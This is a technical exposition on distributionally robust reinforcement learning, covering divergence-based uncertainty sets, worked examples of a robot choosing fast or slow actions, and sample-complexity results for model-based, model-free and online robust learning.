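The growth of φ has another consequence when there are infinitely many states, such as positions on a continuous floor. If φ grows no faster than t, balls generally lack a property called weak compactness, according to a survey also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). There may then be no worst distribution, only a sequence of ever worse ones.

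The real environment may reach next states that have probability zero in the simulator, which is usually called support shift. Contamination, unrestricted total variation and Wasserstein balls allow support shift, while chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls exclude it. Allowing it creates a difficulty for a learner that must explore the simulator, because the learner cannot observe those states there.

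### Chi-square

The chi-square divergence squares each change in probability and divides it by the simulator's probability:

$$D_{\chi^2}(P,P^\circ)=\sum_{s'}\frac{\big(P(s')-P^\circ(s')\big)^2}{P^\circ(s')}$$

Adding probability to a rare next state is expensive, and adding it to an impossible one is infinitely expensive. Unlike total variation, the divergence has no upper limit, so a radius of 1 is not extreme. Shi and colleagues give its dual formula as

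$$\max_\alpha\Big\{\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s')[V]_\alpha(s')-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{P^\circ}\big([V]_\alpha\big)}\Big\}$$

When nothing needs cutting, the worst case is the simulator's average minus √ρ standard deviations of the next state's value. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.30 for fast and about 0.23 for slow. A radius of 1 subtracts one standard deviation, which leaves 0.60 for fast and about 0.62 for slow, so the robot goes slowly. This worst case raises the chance of a fall when going fast from 0.1 to 0.4, and the chance of a delay when going slowly from 0.3 to about 0.76.

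The cut-off α keeps the formula from giving impossibly low values. In this ball, the worst that can happen to slow is a delay, which is worth 0.5, so slow's value cannot fall below 0.5 at any radius. At radius 3, subtracting √3 standard deviations from slow's average would give about 0.45, but with α = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5.

In Panaganti and Kalathil's gambler example, the simulated coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the chi-square radius is 0.2. The probability of heads can then fall by √(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4), to about 0.38, and a gambler who loses a bet still loses only the stake. This is much closer to what one would mean by a biased coin than the total variation ball is.

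### Kullback-Leibler

According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, Kullback-Leibler is the most common φ-divergence in the field. It is the average, under the altered distribution, of the logarithm of how much each probability has changed:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P,P^\circ)=\sum_{s'}P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{P^\circ(s')}$$

The standard dual formula is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\rho\Big\}$$

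with the value at λ = 0 taken as a limit. One can think of λ as a price. If nature had to pay λ for each unit of divergence, it would choose the distribution

$$P(s')\;\propto\;P^\circ(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$$

This multiplies each simulator probability by a factor that shrinks as the state's value rises, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The best λ is normally the one that puts the resulting distribution exactly one radius away from the simulator's. A next state that is impossible in the simulator stays impossible, because any factor times zero is zero.

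With a KL radius of 0.154, the best Lagrange multiplier for fast is about 0.74. The odds of reaching the goal instead of falling drop from 9:1 to about 7:3, and the average drops to about 0.70. For slow, the probability of reaching the goal falls from 0.7 to about 0.43 and the average to about 0.716, so the robot again goes slowly. This radius allows a fair comparison with total variation because both balls reduce fast to 0.70, but slow averages 0.716 with the KL ball and 0.65 with the total variation ball.

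Pinsker's inequality, which Wang and Zou cite, bounds the total variation distance by √(D_KL/2), so a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.154 fits inside a total variation ball of radius about 0.28. The converse doesn't hold, because once a total variation ball includes a next state that the simulator never produces, no Kullback-Leibler ball of finite radius can contain it.

Close to the simulator, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls have almost the same shape. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* gives a formula for the statistical radius of any φ-divergence whose φ is smooth near 1, and the radius is proportional to the curvature of φ at that point. The curvature is 2 for chi-square and 1 for Kullback-Leibler, so the chi-square radius should be twice as large. (Total variation has a kink at 1, so the formula doesn't apply to it.)

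The two balls differ more at larger radii, mostly in how much they let the probability of a rare disaster rise. Tripling fast's probability of a fall from 0.1 to 0.3 takes a chi-square radius of about 0.44 but a Kullback-Leibler radius of only 0.154. That is about a third of the chi-square radius, whereas for small changes the ratio is about half. A user worried that the simulator understates rare accidents therefore gets more protection from the Kullback-Leibler ball at matched radii.

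### Wasserstein

None of the distances so far takes account of which states resemble each other. In a total variation ball, moving probability from the goal to a position a centimetre away costs nature the same as moving it to the bottom of a cliff. The Wasserstein distance charges for how far the probability travels. The user supplies a distance d between states, and for a plan ν that specifies how much probability goes from each state x to each state y, the total cost is the sum of amounts times distances. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one distribution into the other:

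$$D_W(P,P^\circ)=\min_{\nu}\sum_{x,y}\nu(x,y)\,d(x,y)^p$$

Xu and colleagues allow any power p of at least 1, and with p = 1 the cost is simply proportional to distance. If all distinct states are at distance 1 from one another, the result is total variation again. The standard dual formula is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s')\,\min_{y}\big[V(y)+\lambda\, d(s',y)^p\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}$$

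λ is again a penalty, this time on transport. For each next state s′ that the simulator produces, the inner minimum is attained at the replacement state y that is worst for the agent after adding a penalty that grows with distance from s′. y need not be a state that the simulator ever produces after this action, so the ball allows support shift, but mainly to nearby states.

Suppose the goal and the delay are at distance 1, the delay and the fall are also at distance 1, and the goal and the fall are at distance 2. Each unit of transport can then lower the average by 0.5. With p = 1 and a radius of 0.2, the worst case lowers both actions by 0.1, fast to 0.80 and slow to 0.75. If the fall is instead at distance 10 from both other states, the worst-case averages stay the same, because nature can still turn 0.2 of the goal probability into a delay under either action. But it can now add at most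 0.02 to the probability of a fall. Hwang and Hong want this kind of limit for their drone in a gust of wind.

At a small radius, no choice of distances will make the robot prefer slow in this example. Nature can change the goal probability after slow in any way it can after fast, using the same amount of the radius, and after slow it can also turn delays into falls.

The extra control takes more work, because the user has to supply a distance between every pair of states. This is easy when the states are positions in a room, but it is less clear what distance to put between a robot with a low battery and one with a jammed wheel.

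### Why the balls disagree about fast and slow

| Uncertainty set | Unseen next states | Fast | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | no | 0.90 | 0.85 | fast |
| Contamination, R = 0.2 | yes | 0.72 | 0.68 | fast |
| Total variation, radius 0.2 | yes | 0.70 | 0.65 | fast |
| Total variation, radius 0.2, restricted | no | 0.70 | 0.75 | slow |
| Chi-square, radius 1 | no | 0.60 | 0.62 | slow |
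| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.154 | no | 0.70 | 0.716 | slow |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.75 | fast |

The full total variation ball lowers an action's value by the radius times the gap in value between the best and worst next states. Both actions can reach the goal, and nature can turn either into a fall, so the gap is 1 for both and each loses 0.2 at a radius of 0.2. Fast stays 0.05 ahead at every radius up to 0.7, where slow has no goal probability left for nature to remove, and slow becomes the better action only beyond a radius of 0.8. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes (2023)* makes a related observation about contamination, whose penalty doesn't depend on the policy. It also notes a close resemblance to its own results for balls based on the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.

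Fast and slow receive the same penalty in this example because their best next states are worth the same. If there were a third action, "wait", that led to a delay with certainty, the full total variation ball would subtract only 0.1 from it, not 0.2, because its best next state is worth 0.5.

The chi-square ball lowers the expected value by a multiple of the standard deviation, which depends on the simulator's probabilities. The fast action loses more than the slow one because it mixes the best outcome with the worst, so its value varies more. Restricting the total variation ball has a similar effect because it shrinks the gap for the slow action to 0.5.

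Which action is better also depends on the radius. Slow overtakes fast at a radius of 0.1 in the restricted total variation ball, about 0.10 in the Kullback-Leibler ball and about 0.5 in the chi-square ball. A chi-square radius of 0.444 would reduce fast to 0.70, as total variation does at 0.2, and slow would be almost equal at about 0.697. Chi-square therefore favours the steadier action only once the radius is large enough to outweigh the difference in averages.

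In this example, fast is the robust choice under every ball that allows a fall after slow, and slow is the robust choice under every ball that excludes it, at the radius in the table. Choosing a divergence therefore involves a judgement about the simulator's zero probabilities. A zero may reflect physics, as when a robot can't be in two rooms at once, or it may mean only that nobody wrote code for the event. A user who chooses a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler ball accepts all the zeros, usually without having looked at them.

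This is most serious for a deterministic simulator, which always produces the same next state for a given state and action, so all its probabilities are 0 or 1. The chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls around it contain only the simulator itself at any radius, so the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. The action "Wait" is deterministic, so it keeps its value of 0.5 in both balls, while the full total variation ball of radius 0.2 reduces it to 0.40. Many physics simulators are deterministic unless the user adds noise. With a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler ball, the noise model then determines which errors the policy will guard against.

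## Learning a robust policy from simulator samples alone

The worst cases for fast and slow came from a table of the simulator's probabilities. A learner with only a generative model must estimate this table from samples. Its sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best. Panaganti and Kalathil take the most direct approach with their algorithm, Robust Empirical Value Iteration (REVI).

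### The algorithm step by step

1. For every state-action pair, draw N next states from the simulator.
2. Estimate each transition probability by the share of the N samples that landed in that next state. This gives the estimated centre P̂.
3. Put a ball of the chosen radius ρ around P̂ at every state and action.
4. Set Q(s, a) to zero everywhere, then repeat the following update K times, where 𝒰̂(s, a) is the ball around the estimate:

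$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\,\in\,\widehat{\mathcal U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

5. In each state, pick the action with the highest Q.

Q(s, a) is an estimate of the robust value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. All the sampling happens in the first step, and the rest is computation, using a dual formula for each minimum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy has a value above 10, and 63 rounds are enough for ε = 1.

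The last two steps can use another solver. Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, estimate the centre of the uncertainty set in the same way, treat nature as a second player, and pass the estimated game to any program that finds an equilibrium. Their guarantee covers uncertainty sets of many shapes, provided each set changes gradually as its centre moves.

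### Why the estimated worst case is too high

In an ordinary MDP, the estimated average value of the next state is unbiased, meaning that it may be too high or too low in any one batch of samples but is right on average. In a robust MDP, the estimated worst-case value is biased.

Take the fast and slow actions again, with a chi-square ball of radius 1. If the learner draws a single sample for fast, the estimated centre is deterministic and its ball contains nothing else. Nature then has no options, so the estimated worst case is the value of whichever state came up. That is 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.900. Larger samples give the following averages:

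| Samples per action | Fast, average estimate | Slow, average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 0.685 |
| 8 | 0.691 | 0.648 |
| 100 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| True worst case | 0.600 | 0.621 |

With eight samples, there is still a 43% chance that none contains a fall, in which case no model in the estimated ball includes one. The error is large enough to change the decision, because with up to eight samples fast looks better on average, although slow has the better worst case.

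The dual formulas explain why the error always has this sign. For total variation, each value of α gives an expression that is linear in the centre, so its estimate is unbiased. The learner then takes the highest of these estimates, which is too high on average because the estimates are noisy. The chi-square and Kullback-Leibler formulas produce the same upward bias because in both the worst case is a convex function of the centre. This bias makes policies look safer than they are, though it disappears as N grows.

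### How the proof handles the bias

Panaganti and Kalathil split the learned policy's shortfall into three parts. The first is the loss from stopping after K rounds, which is at most 2γ^(K+1)/(1 − γ)² and becomes negligible as K grows. The second is the difference between the best robust values in the true and estimated problems, and the third is the difference between the learned policy's robust values in those two problems. The second and third are each at most γ/(1 − γ) times the gap between the estimated and true worst case at a single state and action, where the factor γ/(1 − γ) accounts for the horizon.

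The usual tools for bounding such a gap are concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average of N samples strays from its expected value. They are little help if the expected value is itself wrong. For total variation, Panaganti and Kalathil therefore replace the gap with something larger but unbiased. Writing w(V) for the true worst-case average and ŵ(V) for the estimated one, they prove

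$$\big|\widehat w(V)-w(V)\big|\;\le\;2\max_{\mu}\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(\widehat P(s')-P^\circ(s')\big)\,\mu(s')\Big|$$

where μ ranges over all ways of assigning each state a number no larger in size than 1/(1 − γ). Nature's minimisation has disappeared from the right-hand side. For any fixed μ, what remains is an ordinary sampling error with expected value zero.

The bound now has to hold for every μ at once, and there are infinitely many. Panaganti and Kalathil cover them with a finite grid, fine enough that every μ is close to a grid point, and require the inequality to hold at every grid point. With 10 states, values up to 10 and a spacing of 0.1, their formula allows for about 6 × 10²⁴ grid points. The chance of a large error at any one point falls exponentially with N, so N only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of points. In this example the logarithm is about 57. It is proportional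 to the number of states, so the grid adds a factor of |S| to the number of samples.

The grid also handles the dependence between P̂ and the values in the minimisation. Both come from the same samples, so the learner can't treat the values as fixed in advance. A bound that holds for every possible assignment of values also holds for the ones the learner computes.

### The first bounds, with numbers

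For total variation, REVI needs this many samples per state-action pair:

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{72\,\gamma^2|S|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{144\,\gamma|S||A|}{\delta\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The learned policy is then within ε of the best robust value with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Consider a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, whose whole kernel has only 400 entries. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 94 million samples per state-action pair, or 3.8 billion in all. The policy is then within 1 of the optimum with probability at least 90%, where values can reach 10.

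Nobody would collect that many samples, and Panaganti and Kalathil's experiments use between 100 and 5,000 per pair. The learned policy comes close to the optimal robust one when N is large enough. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows. Ignoring the logarithm, halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 4, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 16. Doubling the number of states also multiplies the total by 4, because there are twice as many pairs and each needs twice as many samples.

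The chi-square bound has the same form, with an extra factor of 2ρ + 1. With ρ = 1 and the same numbers, it gives about 256 million samples per pair. The Kullback-Leibler bound is far worse because it includes the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{2\lambda+4}{\lambda(1-\gamma)}\Big)$$

where λ is a positive constant that depends on the problem. Whatever λ is, at γ = 0.9 this factor alone exceeds e²⁰, or 485 million. Panaganti and Kalathil point out that an earlier Kullback-Leibler bound by Zhou and colleagues (2021) had the same exponential dependence on the horizon, hidden in a constant.

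For total variation, REVI's sample bound is larger than that of the best methods for ordinary learning by a factor of |S|/(1 − γ). Panaganti and Kalathil said they did not know whether this extra factor was fundamental or came from their proof. Later work showed that it came from the proof.

### Removing the extra factors

Xu and colleagues removed the factor of |S| for problems that end after a fixed number of steps H. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and draws fresh samples for each one, so the values computed for step h + 1 are independent of the samples for step h. They also tailor their grid to each type of ball, which avoids covering every assignment of values to states. For total variation with H = 10, and with the 90% confidence and other numbers used before, their theorem requires about 524 million samples in all. That is a seventh of REVI's total, even though the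 algorithm must sample each of the 40 pairs separately at each of 10 steps. They also proved the first bound for Wasserstein balls.

Shi and colleagues returned to the discounted problem and to essentially the same algorithm as REVI. To deal with the dependence between the values and the samples, they used leave-one-out arguments, which analyse versions of the problem with some of the samples removed. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their total for a total variation ball is

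$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\;\rho\}\;\varepsilon^2}$$

They also proved a lower bound that grows in the same way, so no algorithm can improve on this rate. Their upper bounds hold for any planner that solves the estimated problem accurately enough.

The table compares the rates for 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, which would multiply the figure for REVI's total variation bound by about 940.

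| Problem | Source of the bound | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | earlier work | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 40,000 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | Panaganti and Kalathil | \|S\|²\|A\| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 4,000,000 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | Shi and colleagues | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1 − γ)²ρε²) | 20,000 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 1 | Panaganti and Kalathil | \|S\|²\|A\|(1 + ρ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 8,000,000 |
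| Chi-square, ρ = 1 | Shi and colleagues | \|S\|\|A\|(1 + ρ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 800,000 |

"Optimal" describes how the number of samples grows, but the number remains uncertain. Shi and colleagues leave the constant in their upper bound unspecified. At γ = 0.9, their lower bound applies only when ε is below about 0.005. For ε = 0.004 and ρ = 0.2, it implies that the hardest problems of this size need at least 13,000 samples, or about 330 per pair. REVI's formula gives trillions of samples per pair for the same accuracy.

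### When robust learning is cheaper

With a total variation ball of radius ρ, learning the robust policy never takes more samples than ordinary learning, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If ρ is below 1 − γ, the two rates are the same. Above that, the robust problem needs fewer samples by a factor of ρ/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2.

The saving comes from the spread of the values, meaning the gap between the best state's robust value M and the worst state's m. In an ordinary MDP with γ = 0.99 the gap can be as large as 100, because a good starting position can keep paying off for the whole horizon. A total variation ball lets nature send the process to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, whatever the simulator's probabilities are. Since no reward exceeds 1, it follows that

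$$M\;\le\;1+\gamma\big[(1-\rho)M+\rho\,m\big]\qquad\text{and so}\qquad M-m\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.2, the spread is at most 4.8. A good position is worth little more than the few steps the agent can expect before nature takes it away. (The version of this bound that Shi and colleagues use is slightly looser, 1/(γ max{1 − γ, ρ}).)

When the spread is smaller, mistakes about where an action leads matter less. In the proof, the number of samples per pair is proportional to the spread divided by (1 − γ)²ε². The ordinary spread, 1/(1 − γ), gives the ordinary rate, and the robust spread, 1/ρ, gives the robust rate.

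This comparison uses the same ε for both problems, but an error of 1 matters more in the robust problem, where values differ by at most 5, than in the ordinary one, where they differ by up to 100. If the user instead asks for an error of at most a tenth of the largest possible spread, ε is 10 for the ordinary problem and about 0.5 for the robust one, and by the same formulas the robust problem needs 20 times as many samples. A fixed ε is the right choice if, for example, the reward is money. If the user mainly wants to tell good plans from bad ones, the robust problem's saving in samples under a fixed ε is partly an effect of the scale.

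### When it is dearer

Shi and colleagues prove that, with a chi-square ball, the robust problem needs more samples than the ordinary one at some radii. At a radius near 1, their upper and lower bounds agree, and the robust problem needs more samples by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, it provably needs more for radii between about 0.01 and 5, and again above about a million. Between 5 and a million, the lower bound is below the ordinary rate and the upper bound is above it, so the theory doesn't settle which problem is harder. In the abstract of the journal version, in *Operations Research*, Shi and colleagues write that the chi-square requirement "far exceeds" the ordinary one, but their theorems support this only for the two ranges where the robust problem provably needs more samples. The upper range has little practical relevance, because a radius of a million differs from a radius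 of ten thousand only if the simulator has probabilities below about 1 in 10,000.

Rare next states cause much of the difficulty. Suppose an action in the simulator leads to a fall with probability 0.001 and otherwise succeeds. In a chi-square ball of radius 1 around the simulator's distribution, the worst-case probability of a fall is about 0.033. If the simulator's probability were 0.002, the worst case would be about 0.047. An error of 0.001 in estimating the simulator's probability therefore changes the worst case by about 0.014. This happens because the gap between the two probabilities depends on the standard deviation, which rises steeply when the simulator's probability is close to zero. In a total variation ball, the same estimation error changes the worst case by only 0.001.

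Kullback-Leibler balls have the same weakness. If the simulator produces a fall once in 10,000 tries, a ball of radius 0.154 lets nature raise this to about 3%. A learner that draws 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of seeing no fall. It then estimates the probability as zero, and the ball around its estimate excludes falls. To estimate the worst case, the learner first has to find out which disasters the simulator can produce. An unrestricted total variation ball makes this step unnecessary, because nature can cause any of them after any action.

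Bounds for Kullback-Leibler balls therefore often depend on the smallest positive transition probability in the simulator, written p_min here. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives, for s-rectangular sets, a total of order

$$\frac{|S||A|}{p_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The sample bound does not grow exponentially with the horizon, but one of the underlying results requires at least 12/p_min samples per state-action pair, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For 10 states, 4 actions, p_min = 0.001 and 90% confidence, this minimum is about 116,000 samples per pair, regardless of the desired accuracy.

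The best known rate for Kullback-Leibler balls is still improving. Wang (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, reports that the best earlier upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of 1/(p_min(1 − γ)) or 1/(1 − γ)², whichever is larger. At γ = 0.9 and p_min = 0.001, this factor is 10,000. For radii below 1, Wang's upper bound improves on the earlier one by a factor of at least the smaller of 1/p_min and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this example. Wang's lower bound holds for every radius, whereas the earlier ones covered only a limited range.

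The Kullback-Leibler bounds of Panaganti and Kalathil and of Xu and colleagues are proportional to 1/ρ², so they go to infinity as the radius ρ goes to zero. But at radius zero the robust problem is the ordinary one, which takes a finite number of samples. This growth is therefore a flaw in the analysis and doesn't mean that slightly robust policies are hard to learn. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) gives a bound for Kullback-Leibler balls that stays finite as the radius goes to zero.

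Most of this theory concerns discounted rewards. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves optimal rates for total variation when the goal is the long-run average reward per step, and lists other divergences as an open problem.

### Learning without storing the kernel

REVI stores an estimate of the simulator's transition kernel. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the estimate has up to ten million entries, although a program can omit next states that were never sampled. A model-free method stores only the Q-values, 10,000 numbers in this example, and updates them as samples arrive.

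Wang and Zou give such a method for the contamination set, in which nature replaces a fraction R of the simulator's distribution. They write it for costs. In terms of rewards, after the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, robust Q-learning makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma(1-R)\,V(s')+\gamma R\,\min_{x}V(x)\Big],\qquad V(x)=\max_{b}Q(x,b)$$

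The step size α controls how far the old estimate moves towards the new one in brackets. If R = 0, the update is ordinary Q-learning. Suppose Q(s, a) is 5, the reward is 1, the new state is worth 8 and the worst state is worth 0, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and R = 0.2. The bracket equals 6.76, and Q(s, a) rises to about 5.18. With ordinary Q-learning, the bracket would equal 8.2 and Q(s, a) would rise to 5.32.

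Wang and Zou prove that the Q-values converge to the correct ones if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. They also bound the time this takes. Up to constants and logarithms, a run of

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

steps brings every Q-value within 3ε of its correct value with high probability. Here μ_min is the share of time that the run spends on its least-visited state-action pair, and t_mix is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters. If the run visits 40 pairs equally often, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the first term is 4 million. This matches the bound they cite for ordinary Q-learning, so in this analysis the robustness costs nothing extra.

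This guarantee is still weaker than those for REVI because it concerns the Q-values, not the policy. A lemma of Panaganti and Kalathil shows that a policy based on approximate Q-values can fall short of the best policy by up to 2/(1 − γ) times the error in those values. At γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a policy within 1 of the best therefore requires Q-values within 0.05, which takes 400 times as many steps as getting them within 1.

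The bound also does not reflect the shorter horizon that contamination creates. At γ = 0.99 and R = 0.05, replacing γ with γ(1 − R) makes 1/(1 − γ)⁵ about 7,500 times smaller. Judging by the bounds alone, ordinary Q-learning with this reduced discount factor therefore needs far fewer samples.

For problems with too many states to list, Wang and Zou approximate the values by a weighted sum of fixed features. Their algorithm replaces the extreme value over all states, which changes abruptly as the weights change, with a smooth approximation. It updates the weights slowly and an auxiliary estimate quickly. The guarantee is more modest here, because the algorithm evaluates a given policy rather than searching for the best one, and it converges to a point where small changes in the weights no longer help, which may not be the best choice of weights. Each update also contains a sum over all states,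 so as written the algorithm suits only problems where a program can go through every state at each step.

### When one sample is not enough

The worst case over a contamination set is linear in the set's centre, so an estimate of it from one sampled next state is unbiased. Robust Q-learning can therefore use each next state as it arrives.

Under the other divergences, the same shortcut solves a different problem. With a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler ball around a single sample, nature has no other distribution to choose, so the algorithm learns the ordinary, non-robust values. A total variation ball around a single state is the same set as a contamination set with R = ρ, so an algorithm that used it with one sample at a time would converge smoothly to the contamination values. For fast at ρ = 0.2, it would give 0.72 instead of the correct 0.70.

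The simplest remedy is to draw a batch of samples for each update, large enough to make the bias negligible. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* does this for Kullback-Leibler balls, with a batch for every state-action pair in every round. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) notes that the required batch size usually grows as a power of 1/ε, and studies an alternative that updates two estimates at different speeds. Such schemes can average out errors over many updates, without a large batch for each one.

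Another remedy removes the bias altogether by means of multilevel Monte Carlo. In the table for fast, the average estimate falls from 0.900 with one sample to 0.810 with two, 0.749 with four and 0.691 with eight. The true worst case is the first of these plus all the later corrections:

$$0.900-0.090-0.061-0.058-\dots=0.600$$

Computing every correction would take infinitely many samples. The method computes only one, chosen at random, and divides it by the probability of choosing it. Corrections that need large batches are rarely chosen but get more weight when they are, so the estimate is right on average.

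The average number of samples per estimate depends on how fast the probabilities fall. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023), which applies the method to Kullback-Leibler balls, picks correction number n = 0, 1, 2, … with probability g(1 − g)ⁿ. Correction 0 needs two samples, and each later correction needs twice as many as the one before. With g = 0.6 the average is six samples, but with g at or below 0.5 it is infinite, because the batches then grow at least as fast as their probabilities fall. An earlier version of the method, by Liu and colleagues (2022), needed infinitely many samples on average in every round.

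Even when the average batch size is finite, a single update may occasionally need a very large batch. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) therefore caps the number of samples a correction can use. This brings back a small bias, which the user can reduce by raising the cap. The paper gave the first sample-complexity bounds for model-free learning with total variation and chi-square balls. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses a similar cap for chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls when the goal is the average reward. In each round, its algorithm estimates only how much the robust update has changed since the previous round.

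## Learning when the simulator must be explored

REVI and its successors can draw samples from any state, but many simulators can only run whole episodes. In the setting considered here, each episode lasts H steps and begins at a fixed start state. The learner can then explore only the states it can reach under the simulator's kernel, while the importance of each state depends on the worst kernel in the ball.

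### Online learning and robust regret

Papers on this problem call it "online" learning, but the learner interacts only with the centre model. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the learner runs K episodes, all in the training environment, and revises its policy after each one. Some introductions suggest that the learner interacts with the real world instead. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by settings such as healthcare, where, according to the paper, agents have to learn from the real world because no good simulator exists. In its mathematics, though, all the data come from the kernel at the centre of the ball, and the guarantee is about the ball around it.

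These papers measure progress by robust regret. If the learner uses policy π_k in episode k, its robust regret after K episodes is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V^{*}(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\Big]$$

V* is the best achievable robust value, and the second term is the robust value of the policy used in episode k. If these are 0.75 and 0.70, the episode adds 0.05 to the regret, whatever happened in the simulator. A crash during training does not itself add to the regret. Rewards lost in the real environment don't count either, and regret measured there is a different quantity.

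Robust regret matters because it converts into sample complexity. When training ends, the learner picks one of its K policies at random, and that policy's expected shortfall is Regret(K)/K. If the regret is 100√K, the shortfall falls to 0.1 after a million episodes. If the regret grows in proportion to K, the shortfall never shrinks.

### A state that the simulator rarely visits

Suppose that at one step of the episode a simulated robot tips over with probability 0.001, and that lying on its side is its worst state. One of two actions rights it, and choosing the wrong one reduces the return by 1. In the simulator this mistake reduces the average return by 0.001, so an ordinary learner can ignore it. In a total variation ball of radius 0.2, nature can raise the probability of tipping over to 0.201, and the mistake then reduces the average return by about 0.2.

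The robust learner therefore has to get this action right, but 1,000 episodes give it only one visit on average, and there is a 37% chance that they give it none. If telling the two actions apart takes 50 tries, the learner needs about 50,000 episodes, whereas with a generative model it would need 50 samples. If the simulated robot never tips over, no number of episodes will help. Even then, nature can tip it over with probability 0.2, because an unrestricted total variation ball allows next states that the simulator never produces.

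Lu and colleagues prove that this can make every algorithm fail. Their example has a good state with a reward of 1 per step and a bad state with no reward. The episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state, which the simulator never leaves. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q, but the learner doesn't know which is which. In the worst case, the agent moves to the bad state with probability ρ after the first step, so the wrong choice there lowers the expected total reward by ρ(p − q).

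With ρ = 0.2, p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, choosing the worse action adds 0.12 to the regret in each episode. The simulator's data look the same whichever action is better, so in at least one of the two versions the learner's average regret is at least 0.06 per episode, however many episodes it runs. Lu and colleagues string such pieces together over a longer horizon to obtain a regret of order ρHK.

The problem can remain practically unsolvable even if every next state has a positive probability in the simulator. Lu and colleagues point out that this would happen if the good state led to the bad one with probability 2^(−H). With H = 50, the learner would need about 20 trillion episodes to see the bad state once.

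Dong and colleagues earlier claimed a regret proportional to √K for total variation balls, assuming that the simulator can move from any state to any other in one step. Lu and colleagues report an essential flaw in the proof, and *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies flaws in two of the proof's lemmas, so the claim currently has no valid proof.

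### Fail states

To get round the hardness result, Lu and colleagues assume that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, there must then be some state from which no policy can guarantee any reward. The simplest case is a fail state, such as a robot broken beyond repair, which gives no reward and cannot be left in the simulator.

The condition can also hold without a fail state. Lu and colleagues give an example in which the agent moves from a state with no reward to a rewarded one with probability ρ. In the worst case, all of that probability is removed and the agent can never leave the state with no reward, though it can in the simulator.

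The assumption helps in two ways. The total variation formula contains the lowest value of any state, which a learner that can't visit every state may be unable to estimate, and the assumption supplies it. There is also nothing to learn in the trap itself, because every action there is equally worthless. Lu and colleagues prove that, when the lowest value is zero, the worst case over the ball can be written as

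$$\min_{D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\;=\;(1-\rho)\min_{P(s')\,\le\,P^\circ(s')/(1-\rho)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')$$

On the right, nature sends a share ρ of the probability to the trap. Within the remaining share, it can multiply the simulator's probability of each next state by at most 1/(1 − ρ).

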